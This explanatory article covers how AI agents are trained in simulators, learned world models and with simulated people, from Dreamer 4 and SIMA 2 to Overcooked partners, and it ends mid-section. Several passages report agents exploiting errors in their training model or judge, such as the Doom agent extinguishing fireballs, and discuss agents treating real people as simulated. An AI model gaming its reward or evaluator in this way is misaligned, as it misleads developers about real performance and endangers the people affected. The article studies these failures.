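# Simulated People and Game Worlds as Training Grounds for AI Agents

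## Why agents are trained on simulated worlds and simulated people

An AI agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Household robots, self-driving cars and language models that handle refund requests are all agents. Engineers rarely let agents learn entirely on the job. They train and test them in video games, physics software and artificial worlds generated by neural networks. They fill these environments with simulated people, such as pedestrians who step off a kerb, a householder who walks about a kitchen and customers who want refunds.

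Agents are trained in simulation because real experience is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. But what an agent learns there is useful only if it still works where the agent is eventually used. Engineers can make simulated objects fall and slide much as real ones do, but people are harder to simulate because they respond to the agent, and their responses change when the agent does.

### Learning from reward

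An agent chooses its actions using a policy, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines as a mapping from the agent's task and its history of observations and actions to a probability for each action it could take next. In current systems, a neural network usually computes this mapping. A reward is a number that measures progress on the task, and reinforcement learning searches, through interaction, for a policy that collects the most reward over a whole episode. The agent acts and receives rewards, often after a delay, and the training algorithm makes the choices that led to high totals more likely.

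In behaviour cloning, engineers record people doing the task and train a network, by supervised learning, to give high probability to whatever the person did. This needs no reward and no trial and error, but Zhu points out that the network learns only from situations the recorded people got into, and its own actions can lead it into different ones. A small mistake takes it somewhere the recordings barely cover, which makes further mistakes more likely, and the errors compound. Engineers also use behaviour cloning to build simulated people, such as models of human players in cooperative games, so both an agent and the simulated people it interacts with can have this weakness.

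Reinforcement learning doesn't depend on recordings, but it needs a very large number of trials. On a physical robot, each trial takes time, an exploratory movement may break something or hurt someone, and nobody can put a busy room back exactly as it was for another attempt. Simulation mostly removes these problems. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes how modern simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. These simulators can also run faster than real time and repeat an experiment exactly.

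### Hand-written simulators and learned world models

Here, a simulator is software, such as a game engine, in which programmers have written rules for how an artificial environment responds to actions. *A Survey* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives Gazebo and MuJoCo, two standard robotics tools, as examples of such explicit modelling. A world model is instead a neural network that learns from recorded experience to predict how an environment will change after an action. Feeding its predictions back in, step after step, produces a rollout, which is one simulated sequence of observations and actions. Programmers do not have to write the rules, which helps when nobody knows them. However, the rules the network learns cannot be read directly from it, and its predictions become guesswork where data are scarce.

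An April 2026 article in Mint traces the idea to a 1943 book by the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads and try out hypotheses on it before acting. *Business World Model* (2026) places Craik in the same lineage as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In *An on-line algorithm for dynamic reinforcement learning and planning in reactive environments*, Schmidhuber (1990) trained recurrent networks (networks that carry a memory from one step to the next) to predict how an environment would develop, including future reward. Because the model was differentiable, one could calculate how a small change in an action would alter the predicted reward and adjust the policy accordingly.

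Richard Sutton published a similar scheme, Dyna, in the same year, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the two as separate origins, since neither paper cites the other. In both, the agent learns a model from its own interactions, then improves its policy on experience simulated by that model, without waiting for more real experience. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the approach in 2018, using networks to turn what the agent sees into a compact code and training the policy on predictions in that code. Current descendants include Dreamer, an agent that practises inside its own learned model, and Genie, Google DeepMind's generator of explorable worlds.

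Researchers disagree about what such a model should contain. Mint describes Marble, from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, which builds a complete three-dimensional space in advance so that several users can share it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants models that look ahead without picturing every second in between. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that training a large language model already amounts to learning a world model. Li answers that a system with only words has no grounded understanding of what they describe. The dispute also matters for simulated people. Language models train on text full of people's actions and their consequences, so they can play a customer or a neighbour with no further programming, though how well they do so has to be measured.

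### Three jobs for a simulated person

A human proxy is any model that stands in for a person's behaviour while an agent is being trained or tested. It may be an avatar (a virtual human body in a simulator), a formula for how drivers brake, or a language model given a personality description. The effect of an error in the proxy depends on what the proxy is used for.

When an agent trains with a simulated person, it learns from their interactions, so faults in the simulation carry over into the agent's policy. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that training can produce a policy that scores well only by exploiting wrong assumptions about the simulated human.

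When a simulated person is used only to test an agent, its inaccuracies distort the agent's score but don't change its policy. *PACT* (2026) studies household robots that ask people about their needs before being told. It uses ten simulated residents with lasting psychological traits, daily routines and intentions that shift over time. Each hour, a resident acts on its profile, the scene and its own past behaviour. To check the method, the study's protocol compares the simulated intentions with those collected from real participants over several days. Many tests lack such a check. The danger is greatest when the same simulated person both trains and grades the agent, because an error common to both does not show up in the result.

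The proxy can also be the agent's own internal model of how people behave. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) distinguishes world models that replace the physical world during training from those that help check a decision as the robot makes it. A robot that predicts whether the person ahead will step aside before it moves is using a model of people in the second way. If the prediction is wrong, the robot makes its mistake on the job, with a person present.

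### Why people are harder to simulate than objects

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how an agent performs in simulation and in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap and define it as the absolute difference between a policy's expected total reward in the two settings. They distinguish it from the reality gap, which is the difference between the environments themselves. The distinction matters because the environments never match exactly, but a policy can still transfer well if it is robust to the differences.

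Engineers can make simulated objects more realistic by measuring quantities such as the friction of a floor or the delay in a motor and correcting the simulator. They can also vary these quantities at random during training so that the policy does not depend on any one value. These methods work in part because a floor does not change in response to the robot's behavior, whereas people do. A recording of a pedestrian who stopped for a car shows what that pedestrian did in front of that car, at that speed. It does not show what the pedestrian would have done if the car had braked earlier or kept going. If engineers replay the recording against a new driving policy, the pedestrian stops at the same spot whatever the car does.

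Robotics researchers call a human model open-loop if it moves without regard to the robot, like a pedestrian replayed from a recording, and interactive if it responds to the robot. An interactive model predicts how a person would react to a robot action that nobody recorded, but that prediction is an extrapolation. More recordings help only if the robot in them behaved somewhat like the one being trained.

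This leads to what *i-Sim2Real* (Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues, 2022) describes as a chicken and egg problem. Useful examples of people interacting with a robot require a robot that can already interact with people, and training such a robot in simulation requires a model of those people. The Google team trained a robot arm to play cooperative table tennis, where the aim is to keep the rally going. They first recorded a person hitting balls across the table with no robot in play, and used the recordings to build a crude model of the player. They trained a policy against this model in simulation, then moved the policy to the real arm and continued training while the person played. They used the person's hits from this phase to revise the model, then repeated the cycle. After three rounds the model had nearly stopped changing.

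The robot reached rallies of 22 hits on average and 150 at best. For four of the five amateur players, rallies were 70% to 175% longer than with a policy that had the same amount of real-world practice but no revised human model. Across all players the gain was only about 9%, but that figure gives extra weight to the more skilled players and their long rallies. The human model was just sixteen numbers describing the range of the ball's starting positions and velocities and the area where it lands. The model did not react to the robot, and it reflected a player's adaptation only after the engineers rebuilt it from new play. That may be enough for returning a ball, but it would work poorly for simulating a negotiation.

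### Kinds of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely simulated behaviour matches human behaviour on a stated measure. Some measures cover appearance and motion, such as whether the figure looks like a person and moves at human speeds. Others cover single decisions, and test whether the proxy makes the same choices as people in a given situation, and as often. Others cover reactions over a long interaction. By the tenth encounter, a real person remembers the other nine, and may have grown trusting or impatient, or learned what the agent will put up with. Success on one kind of measure is weak evidence of success on the others.

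Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, tested how well this resemblance predicts usefulness in training. They built eight models of motorway drivers and six models of a person handing over an object, most of them fitted to recordings of real people, and scored each on how closely it matched the recordings. They then trained a robot policy against each model and evaluated every policy against separate models fitted to different recordings.

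A simulated driver can match human driving statistics and still not drive like a human. One driver model, a simple neural network made by behaviour cloning, matched the human distributions of speed, acceleration and spacing more closely on average than any of the other seven models. When it controlled the car, it had a crash rate of 63% and went off the road in 75% of cases. Two older rule-based models matched these distributions less closely but never crashed.

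That average likeness did not reliably predict how useful a partner was for training. On the motorway, picking a partner by likeness gave the best choice, to within rounding, even though that partner crashed. In the handover task, the same measure picked the worst of the six. Training with a close match to the test driver did not always help either. Against one rule-based driver model, policies trained with five other models outscored the policy trained with its direct counterpart. Jiang and colleagues suspect that difficult partners produce more robust policies, but only up to a point, since cars that accelerated at random crashed even more and trained poor drivers. No live person took part in these trials, so they show how policies transfer from one proxy to another, but not how the policies would treat a human being.

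### A robot at a doorway

An invented example shows how likeness and usefulness can differ. A robot and a person arrive at a narrow doorway together. If the robot goes and the person yields, the robot gains 1. If it goes and the person does not yield, it loses 5. If it waits, it gains 0. If *p* is the share of people who yield, going is worth *p* − 5(1 − *p*) on average, or 6*p* − 5. Going is therefore better than waiting only if more than five in six people yield.

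Suppose the robot trains with an avatar that yields 95% of the time. Going is then worth +0.70, so the robot learns to go. Real people in the building yield only 70% of the time, so going is worth −0.80 with them. The performance gap is 1.50 per doorway, and further testing with the same avatar will not reveal it.

The avatar's yield rate was off by 25 percentage points. An avatar that yields 45% of the time would be off by just as much, but it would teach the robot to wait, which is the right choice among these people. The robot learns the right choice when the avatar's rate is on the same side of 5/6 as the real rate. A robot that learned to wait would do badly, however, if real people yielded 95% of the time. It would forgo 0.70 at every door, and because it would never go, it would never gather the evidence that could correct it.

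Suppose the 95% was accurate when the engineers measured it in the robot's first week, when people stood back to watch. A month later, people are used to a machine that always goes first, some are annoyed, and the rate has dropped to 70%. The avatar predicted the single decision perfectly but failed over the long interaction because people's behavior changed, partly because of how the robot itself acted.

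### Two errors

The doorway robot mistakenly relies on simulated people as if they were real. Its policy suits the avatar, but the people in the building bear the consequences. Developers can make the same mistake by treating a good score against simulated customers or pedestrians as a finding about real ones.

An agent can also treat real people as if they were simulated. In training, a robot that collides with someone loses five points and the episode starts again. Suppose the robot behaves the same way in a real corridor, where people do yield 95% of the time. Its estimate of human behaviour is now correct, and going still has an expected score of +0.70, but the one person in twenty who does not yield may break a hip, and the five-point penalty does not account for that injury. This is an error even if the robot has no beliefs about what is real, because its behaviour would be acceptable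 only if nobody were there to be hurt.

Better data about people would correct the robot that misjudged how often they yield, but not the robot that misjudged what was at stake. It might also hinder agents that do try to tell a test from the real thing, because more lifelike simulated people are harder to distinguish from real ones.

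## Minecraft, SIMA 2 and Genie 3 as sources of a world model

Video games suit the study of world models because software can record every frame together with the key presses that led to it. Researchers can also compare a model with the game it imitates, which is much harder to do with a real kitchen or street. Minecraft, a game of mining and building in randomly generated landscapes, is a common choice. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a pickaxe, dig stone with it, and then make better tools, so an agent has to get a long series of steps right.

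### How an agent practises inside a learned model

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presented Dreamer 4, an agent that never played Minecraft during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, with the screen image and the mouse and keyboard actions recorded 20 times a second.

The first step is to compress each frame, which contains hundreds of thousands of pixels, most of little use to the agent. One network encodes the frame as a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. During training, the engineers hide a random share of the image, up to 90%, so the network has to reconstruct the missing parts from the rest.

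A second network learns to predict the next compressed frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions. Like an image generator, it starts from random noise and cleans it up in four passes. Small errors can build up over a rollout, so Hafner and colleagues add a little noise to the frames the network has already produced, which makes it less sensitive to its own errors.

The engineers then extend this network to predict when a reward will arrive and what the contractor did next. The rewards cover 20 separate tasks and come from events marked in the recordings, such as picking up a log. Predicting the contractor's actions is behaviour cloning, and it gives the agent its starting policy. The name of the current task can influence the chosen action, but it cannot directly influence the predicted frame. Otherwise the network might learn that diamonds often appear in recordings labelled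 "mine a diamond", and draw one whatever the player did.

In the last stage, the policy practices in rollouts that each start from a moment in the recordings. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next frame and the reward, and the policy picks again. Another part of the network estimates the value *v* of each situation, which is the expected total future reward from that point, with each reward multiplied by 0.997 for every frame of delay. A reward therefore loses half its weight after about 230 frames, or 11.5 seconds of play, and keeps less than 3% after a minute.

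For every step of the rollout, the training algorithm computes *A* = *R* − *v*, where *R* is a revised estimate of the future reward that accounts for what happened later in the rollout. The algorithm makes the action more likely if *A* is zero or positive, meaning things went at least as well as expected, and less likely if *A* is negative. It uses only the sign of *A*, so tasks with large rewards do not dominate training. A penalty keeps the policy close to the cloned one, and the world model stays fixed.

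### What Dreamer 4 achieved in Minecraft

Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond. Hafner and colleagues gave the trained agent 60 minutes in each of 1,000 fresh worlds and used a fixed series of prompts to lead it from one small task to the next. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of the episodes, made an iron one in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%.

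Before Dreamer 4, no agent had learned to find a diamond in Minecraft from recordings alone. The Dreamer 4 team also built an agent by fine-tuning Gemma 3, a general model of images and text, and it reached the iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. OpenAI's older agent, which had learned by copying 270,000 hours of YouTube play, rarely got past making sticks. Imagined practice made Dreamer 4 succeed more often and reach each milestone sooner than its own cloned policy did before that practice. Its lead over the cloning agents grew as the milestones got harder.

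Agents allowed to play the actual game do better. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every copy of Dreamer 3 trained on Minecraft discovered diamonds without using human recordings. Those agents needed about 1,400 hours inside the game, and they used simplified commands for crafting. The recordings-only rule imitates the situation in a household, where an agent could not get that much trial and error as easily as it can in Minecraft.

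The team also tested the model by having a person play inside it. The player tried 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. In the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, the player completed five. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in whole structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model takes in only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes blur or turn into other items. Hafner and colleagues call the model far from a full clone of the game.

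The model could learn much about Minecraft from video without any record of key presses. In one experiment, the network trained on all 2,541 hours of video but received the matching actions for only 100 of them. It still gained 85% of the improvement in pixel accuracy that a full set of actions brings. In another, it received actions only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape, yet it gained 76% of the improvement in the game's two other realms, a lava-filled underworld and a region of black towers. Ordinary web video is therefore a plausible source of training data for future models, although video of a person stepping aside in a corridor does not show why they did so.

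### An agent that exploited errors in its model of Doom

An agent that practises in a learned model gets its rewards from the model's predictions, so it can earn rewards from wrong predictions as easily as from right ones. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) is still the clearest demonstration. Its agent played a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which the player tries to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

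One network compressed each frame to a code *z* of 64 numbers. A second network kept a running memory *h* and used it, the current code and the action to estimate the probability of each possible next code and of the player's death. Both learned from 10,000 episodes of random play. The policy had only 1,088 adjustable numbers. An evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variants and builds on the best, tuned them inside the model.

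In early trials, the policy learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could put it out by moving, which is impossible in the actual game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, describes the agent as optimising against the quirks of a neural network. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the behaviour partly to the policy steering into situations that the model predicted poorly because they were unlike those in the random recordings. The other cause they give is that the policy could read the model's memory *h*, much as if a player could see the variables inside a game engine.

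Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the model more random. The second network assigns probabilities to several possible futures, and the program draws one. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls the draw. Unlikely futures come up more often when it is above 1 and less often when it is below 1. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy at each of five temperatures and then ran each policy 100 times in the game.

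| Temperature τ | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the policy was almost perfect in the model but did worse in the game than random movement, which scored 210. To see how this could happen, suppose the model gives a 5% chance that a monster will fire in the next frame and a 95% chance that it won't (these numbers are invented). Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to 1. At τ = 0.10, the chance of a fireball drops below one in a trillion. At τ = 1.15, it rises to about 7%. In the model at τ = 0.10, the monsters never fired whatever the policy did, so it had nothing to dodge in training.

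Randomness also makes the model harder to exploit, because a policy that puts out fireballs by pushing the network's memory through a particular sequence will often fail if chance disturbs the sequence. At τ = 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the policy scored higher in the game than in the model. At τ = 1.30, the model was so erratic that the policy learned less, though its results varied less from one run to the next.

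The policies' scores in the model did not predict how well they would do in the game. The policy trained at τ = 0.10 scored highest in the model, while the one trained at τ = 1.15, which did best in the game, came fourth. Choosing the setting with the smallest gap between the two scores would also have failed, because the gap was smallest at τ = 1.30 (21 steps), where the policy did worse in the game than at 1.15. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best setting by running the policies in the game.

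This check takes more effort when the figures are people, and adding randomness is a poor substitute. In the doorway example, the avatar yields 95% of the time, while real people yield 70% of the time. Setting the avatar's temperature to 2 would lower its rate to about 81%, just below the five in six needed to make going first the better choice. The robot would learn to wait, which is right for these people. But it would also learn to wait unnecessarily in a building where people really do yield 95% of the time, because the added randomness makes it more cautious regardless of how people behave.

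Dreamer 4 has other protections. Its rollouts start from recorded situations, where the model's predictions are likely to be accurate, and the penalty for straying from the cloned policy discourages behaviour that no contractor showed. Hafner and colleagues also gave the policy extra examples of successful play but kept them out of the model's prediction training. A model trained on too many successes would predict success too often, and an agent practising in it would learn that careless play succeeds.

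### Plans that work in a text model and fail outside it

A world model can predict text instead of images. Agents that book flights or edit code read and write text, and a language model can predict what a program or website will show them next. Zhu explains that the same network can also choose the agent's actions, because a record of an interaction is a single sequence of observations and actions. A network trained to continue that sequence learns a world model by predicting the observations and a policy by predicting the actions.

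In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how far an agent can rely on such predictions. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on tens of thousands of recorded interactions with each of several text environments. Given the history and the agent's latest action, a trained model returned the next message and judged whether the task was complete. Seven commercial language models acted as agents in this simulated environment, and the researchers then replayed each agent's actions in the actual one. The table gives the averages for the Qwen model.

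| Environment | Single predictions exactly right | Tasks solved by acting directly | Tasks solved inside the model | Tasks solved when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 62% | 58% | 59% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 99% | 45% | 42% | 41% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 71% | 99% | 100% | 92% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79% | 30% | 22% | 20% |

The last column shows how often plans made in the model succeeded when replayed outside it. Li and colleagues also divide this rate by the success rate for acting directly, which gives 96% for ALFWorld and 67% for WebShop. The 96% means the agents lost little by working in the model first, but 59% of their replayed plans worked.

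The accuracy of single predictions is at best a rough guide to task success. If errors were independent and any error made the task fail, a model that is right 79% of the time would complete a ten-step task about one time in ten. Success on WebShop was much higher, since many errors concern details the plan does not depend on. TextWorld has the lowest accuracy in the table and the highest success, partly because correct descriptions count as wrong when they are worded differently.

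The averages also hide some failures like those seen in Doom. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the seven agents, solved every TextWorld task inside the world model. When the researchers replayed its actions in the actual game, they solved only 69% of the tasks, compared with 97% when the agent acted in the game directly. The world model had wrongly counted the other 31% as solved. There is no sign that the agent sought out these errors, as the Doom policy did during training, but a developer who looked only at the score inside the world model would be equally misled.

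Li and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the recordings, almost all of which came from GPT-4o. Weaker agents make moves that GPT-4o seldom made. In SciWorld, they trained another model on the same total number of recordings, taken from four different agents. GPT-4o-mini's ratio of replayed to direct success rose from 49% to 81%, even though it was not one of the four. In WebShop, starting a rollout with real search results raised GPT-4o's ratio from 56% to nearly 100%.

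The models were useful as a check before an irreversible step. A WebShop purchase ends the task, so the researchers let agents simulate the checkout first and buy only if the model predicted success. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33% with up to two such checks, but was only 26% with up to 50. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to repeated checks changing the agent's context and pushing it into unfamiliar situations. There may also be a simpler cause, since an agent that keeps trying until the model predicts success gives the model many chances to predict it wrongly.

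### SIMA 2 in games it had not seen

Unlike Dreamer 4, which specializes in a single game, Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 plays many three-dimensional games and takes instructions in ordinary language. It is built from Gemini, Google's family of language models, which can also read images (SIMA Team, 2025, *SIMA 2*). The agent sees the screen and produces text, which software converts into key presses and mouse movements. It can also write out its reasoning or reply to the user. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red one.

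Gemini has general knowledge but plays games poorly until it is trained on them. Without that training, the small version used for SIMA 2 succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. Most of the training data therefore came from people. Some played freely and described afterwards what they had been doing. Others worked in pairs, with one person watching the screen and giving instructions for the other to carry out. The paired recordings are better evidence of what an instruction means because the words came before the action, whereas a description written later may give the player a purpose they never had.

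Recordings of human play contain little reasoning or conversation, so the team had Gemini Pro add some to a small set of successful examples. They then trained the agent by reinforcement learning on tasks whose completion a program could verify. SIMA 2 had roughly twice the success rate of the first SIMA and came close to that of experienced players in the games it had trained on. The human scores are somewhat low, however, because players had the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds.

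This training weakened some of SIMA 2's general abilities. It scored 15% lower than the original Gemini model on a set of competition mathematics problems and about 20% lower on a set of hard science questions. The SIMA Team regards these losses as modest. They probably are for a game companion, but they would matter more in a household robot that had to reason about people as well as move.

The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 in two unfamiliar games, Minecraft and ASKA, a recent game about running a Viking village. SIMA 2 completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, while the first SIMA did so in two. On their first attempts, people who had played other games but not these completed about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The team describes SIMA 2 as approaching this level but warns against reading much into the comparison. When people failed,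 it was mostly because they ran out of time, whereas the agent tended to search in the wrong places. People also stopped being beginners after two or three tasks.

The agent then practised in ASKA without further human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed tasks that looked achievable from the current position, and SIMA 2 attempted them. Another Gemini model scored video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success, and the agent trained on its own scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, it passed fewer than a quarter at the start and all of them by the end. Its average score also rose above the average that the Gemini judge gave experienced players.

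The judge is itself a neural network, so, as with the Doom model, the agent may learn to get high scores from it without getting better at the tasks. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences, but only on a small set of videos. Results in ASKA are a better check, because the game's own rules determine when a player has built something, and they show that at least some of the improvement was real. With a person giving instructions, the agent that had practised got much further through the game's sequence of tools and buildings than the original SIMA 2, and built a shelter within an hour.

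The SIMA Team reports that SIMA 2 struggles with long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and a check that the goal has been met. Its memory is short because a longer one would slow its reactions. It also has difficulty controlling the keyboard and mouse precisely and interpreting complicated three-dimensional scenes. The team hopes the agent's skills will transfer to physical robots, but it tested SIMA 2 only in virtual worlds.

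### Genie 3 and worlds made to order

A commercial game takes years to make, and an agent can run out of things to learn from it. Google DeepMind's Genie models generate new worlds instead. The first, in February 2024, learned from video game footage and produced simple two-dimensional scenes. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) introduced a version that turns a written description into a world, rendered at 24 frames a second, that a person or an agent can move through.

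Genie 3 produces each frame from the description, the frames so far and the user's latest action, without storing a map or three-dimensional plan. If the user turns away from a building and then back, the model has to rely on earlier frames to draw the same building. Its visual memory reaches back about a minute, and a world stays largely consistent for a few minutes. The user can also type in an event, such as a change in the weather or the arrival of a new character.

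Genie 3 can generate varied places on request, such as a canyon or an ancient temple, while Dreamer 4's model simulates only Minecraft. But Hafner and colleagues note that Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button, which is too little for a game like Minecraft, where players choose tools and place individual blocks. They also find that models of Genie's kind still do not reliably simulate the exact physics of objects. An agent could therefore use such a world to practise navigation, such as finding a kitchen, more usefully than tasks that involve handling objects, such as cooking.

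Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledge that Genie 3 allows only a narrow range of actions and a few minutes of continuous interaction. They also say that accurately simulating several independent agents in a shared world remains an open research problem. When Google opened Genie 3 to paying subscribers in January 2026, it limited each exploration to 60 seconds. Waymo has adapted the model to simulate rare events on the road.

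The SIMA Team used Genie 3 to test whether SIMA 2, an agent trained on games, could handle photorealistic scenes. It could find its way to named places in many of them. The agent then practised tasks in generated city scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and the team tested it in generated countryside. Scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the countryside tasks.

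This is weaker evidence than the ASKA shelter. The scores came from the same Gemini judge whose ratings had trained the agent, and a Genie world has no inventory or coordinates to confirm whether the agent reached the red mushroom. Ratings from people who did not know which videos were recorded after practice would help. Genie 3 receives the agent's movements but not its goal, so it has no direct way to generate the thing the agent is looking for, which seems to remove one possible source of error.

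### What these models contain of people

A game recording captures the player's choices as key presses, and it may also show other people's characters on the screen. Dreamer 4 and SIMA 2 learned a good deal from the players at the controls, and their starting policies are in effect models of how contractors and paid participants play. But both teams then trained the agents to succeed and judged them by tasks completed. The tests did not measure how closely the agents still resembled human players.

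An image model represents another character as a part of the picture that tends to move in certain ways, with no separate record of what that character wants or has seen. It may still learn that an opponent with a raised sword usually attacks, because the recordings show it. But it can't keep track of longer relationships. If a world has one minute of visual memory and the agent robbed a shopkeeper two minutes ago, the model has no basis for making the shopkeeper suspicious unless something still in view shows what happened. An agent trained there could learn that people forget a theft almost at once.

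Microsoft's Muse goes further towards modelling the player by predicting both the next image and the next controller action. It learned from about seven years' worth of recorded human matches in Bleeding Edge, a fighting game between teams of four. Besides checking the images, its researchers compared the overall distribution of Muse's actions with that of human play, using the difference between two samples of human play as a baseline.

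That test of human likeness is lenient, because a model can press each button as often as people do but at the wrong moments, much as Jiang and colleagues' cloned driver matched human averages and still crashed. A stricter test would start Muse from a situation in a match outside its training data and measure whether its players attack, retreat or help a teammate as often as people do in that situation. An even stricter one would change what one player does and check whether the others respond as people would. Recorded matches can only partly test this, because the recorded players, like a replayed pedestrian, do not react to the change.

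MIRA, a model of the car-football game Rocket League, learned from matches played by bots. Bots can produce as many matches as a researcher wants, and they can try moves that people rarely make, which helps a model learn how the ball and cars will move. But the simulated opponents are at best good copies of the bots. Testing whether they challenge for the ball or hang back as people do would require recordings of human matches, because a comparison with the training matches would only show whether they play like the bots.

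Odyssey's Agora-1 lets several players share one generated world. This eases one of the problems that Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe, because people decide what their characters do and the model only has to show every player the consequences. Agreement between the players' views is then an important measure of quality, but it doesn't measure how realistic simulated people are. That becomes a concern again once a developer replaces some of the players with learned ones so that an agent can practise at any hour.

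Shared worlds could help answer this question by letting researchers record how people respond to an agent that behaves oddly, which recordings of ordinary matches seldom show. But these people would still know they are playing a game, so a player's willingness to stand in front of a digger in a generated quarry would be little evidence of what they would do in a real one.

Text models raise the problem more directly. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists users' replies, web pages and program output among the things such a model may have to predict. The replay test from *From Word to World* has no simple equivalent for users' replies. A researcher can send the same commands to ALFWorld again to see whether the plan works, but can't test a different first offer on a customer who has already heard one.

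## Overcooked and learned models of human players

In a cooperative game, researchers can train an agent with a simulated player and then let a real person take that player's place. Most of this work uses a simplified version of Overcooked, a 2016 video game about cooks who share a kitchen. Two players on a small grid put three onions into a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving hatch. Each soup earns the pair 20 points. On each step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is directly ahead. Space is tight, so players who fail to anticipate each other spend much of the game blocking each other.

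### Why agents trained by self-play make poor partners

Self-play, which trains an agent with copies of itself, has produced programs that play Go and StarCraft at expert level. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) argues that this success does not carry over to teamwork. In a contest, an agent that expects perfect play from its opponent might pick a move that guarantees 3 points, and it gets 7 if the opponent slips. In a cooperative game, the same expectation may lead the agent to pick a move worth 8 points if its partner responds correctly, but the pair may get only 1 if the partner doesn't.

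Copies of an agent also develop habits that nobody else shares. Researchers call a choice a convention when several options work equally well and the players only have to agree on one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, both players can walk clockwise or both anticlockwise. A self-play agent settles on one direction during training, and because its partner is a copy, it stops meeting players who go the other way. People have no such fixed preference, and Carroll and colleagues saw their self-play agents collide with them repeatedly until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only the top pot. They waited for the person to serve soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one.

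### Training with a cloned player

To find out whether a model of human play would help, Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens and trained separate agents for each.

| Kitchen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The players collide easily in a small space |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player is closer to different equipment, so each should take different jobs |
| Coordination Ring | The players block each other unless they circulate in the same direction |
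| Forced Coordination | Neither player can make and serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across the central counter is quicker than carrying them around it |

They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded them playing in pairs. They discarded pairs that scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone, which left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. They split the games into two groups and used behaviour cloning to train one network on each. One clone became the agent's training partner, and the other, the test clone, stood in for a real person when they measured the agent's score.

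With so few recordings, the researchers made the cloning easier by describing each situation in 64 numbers, such as the distance to the other player and to the nearest onion. The clones still sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same position. In the first three kitchens, most clones playing with copies of themselves scored about as well as an average person. They scored much lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

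During training, the agent treats the clone as part of the environment and learns by reinforcement which actions lead to more soup. At first, the agent let a competent clone do the cooking in most kitchens and never learned to play well. Carroll and colleagues therefore began by training the agent with copies of itself and gradually replaced the copies with the clone. They did not need this step in the Forced Coordination kitchen, where an idle agent gets no reward.

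Self-play agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves, but with the test clone they struggled to do as well as a cloned player would have done in their place. Agents trained with one another in a small group had the same problem. The agent trained with a different clone scored much higher, though still below an agent trained with the test clone itself.

Even small differences between clones could greatly affect performance. In two of the kitchens, the researchers also tried a program that planned its moves by using a clone to predict its partner's next action. The program did well when that clone was also its partner. When it used the training clone for predictions but played with the test clone, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and served little or no soup. To keep the planning manageable, the researchers had made both clones always take their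 most likely action, so neither made the random move that might have broken the loop.

### Why the advantage shrank with real people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one of three types of agent. The clone-trained agent outscored both the self-play agent and the agent from the small group in three kitchens, and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. In some kitchens, people paired with it scored more than pairs of people had. Its overall lead was statistically significant, but smaller than when the agents played with the test clone.

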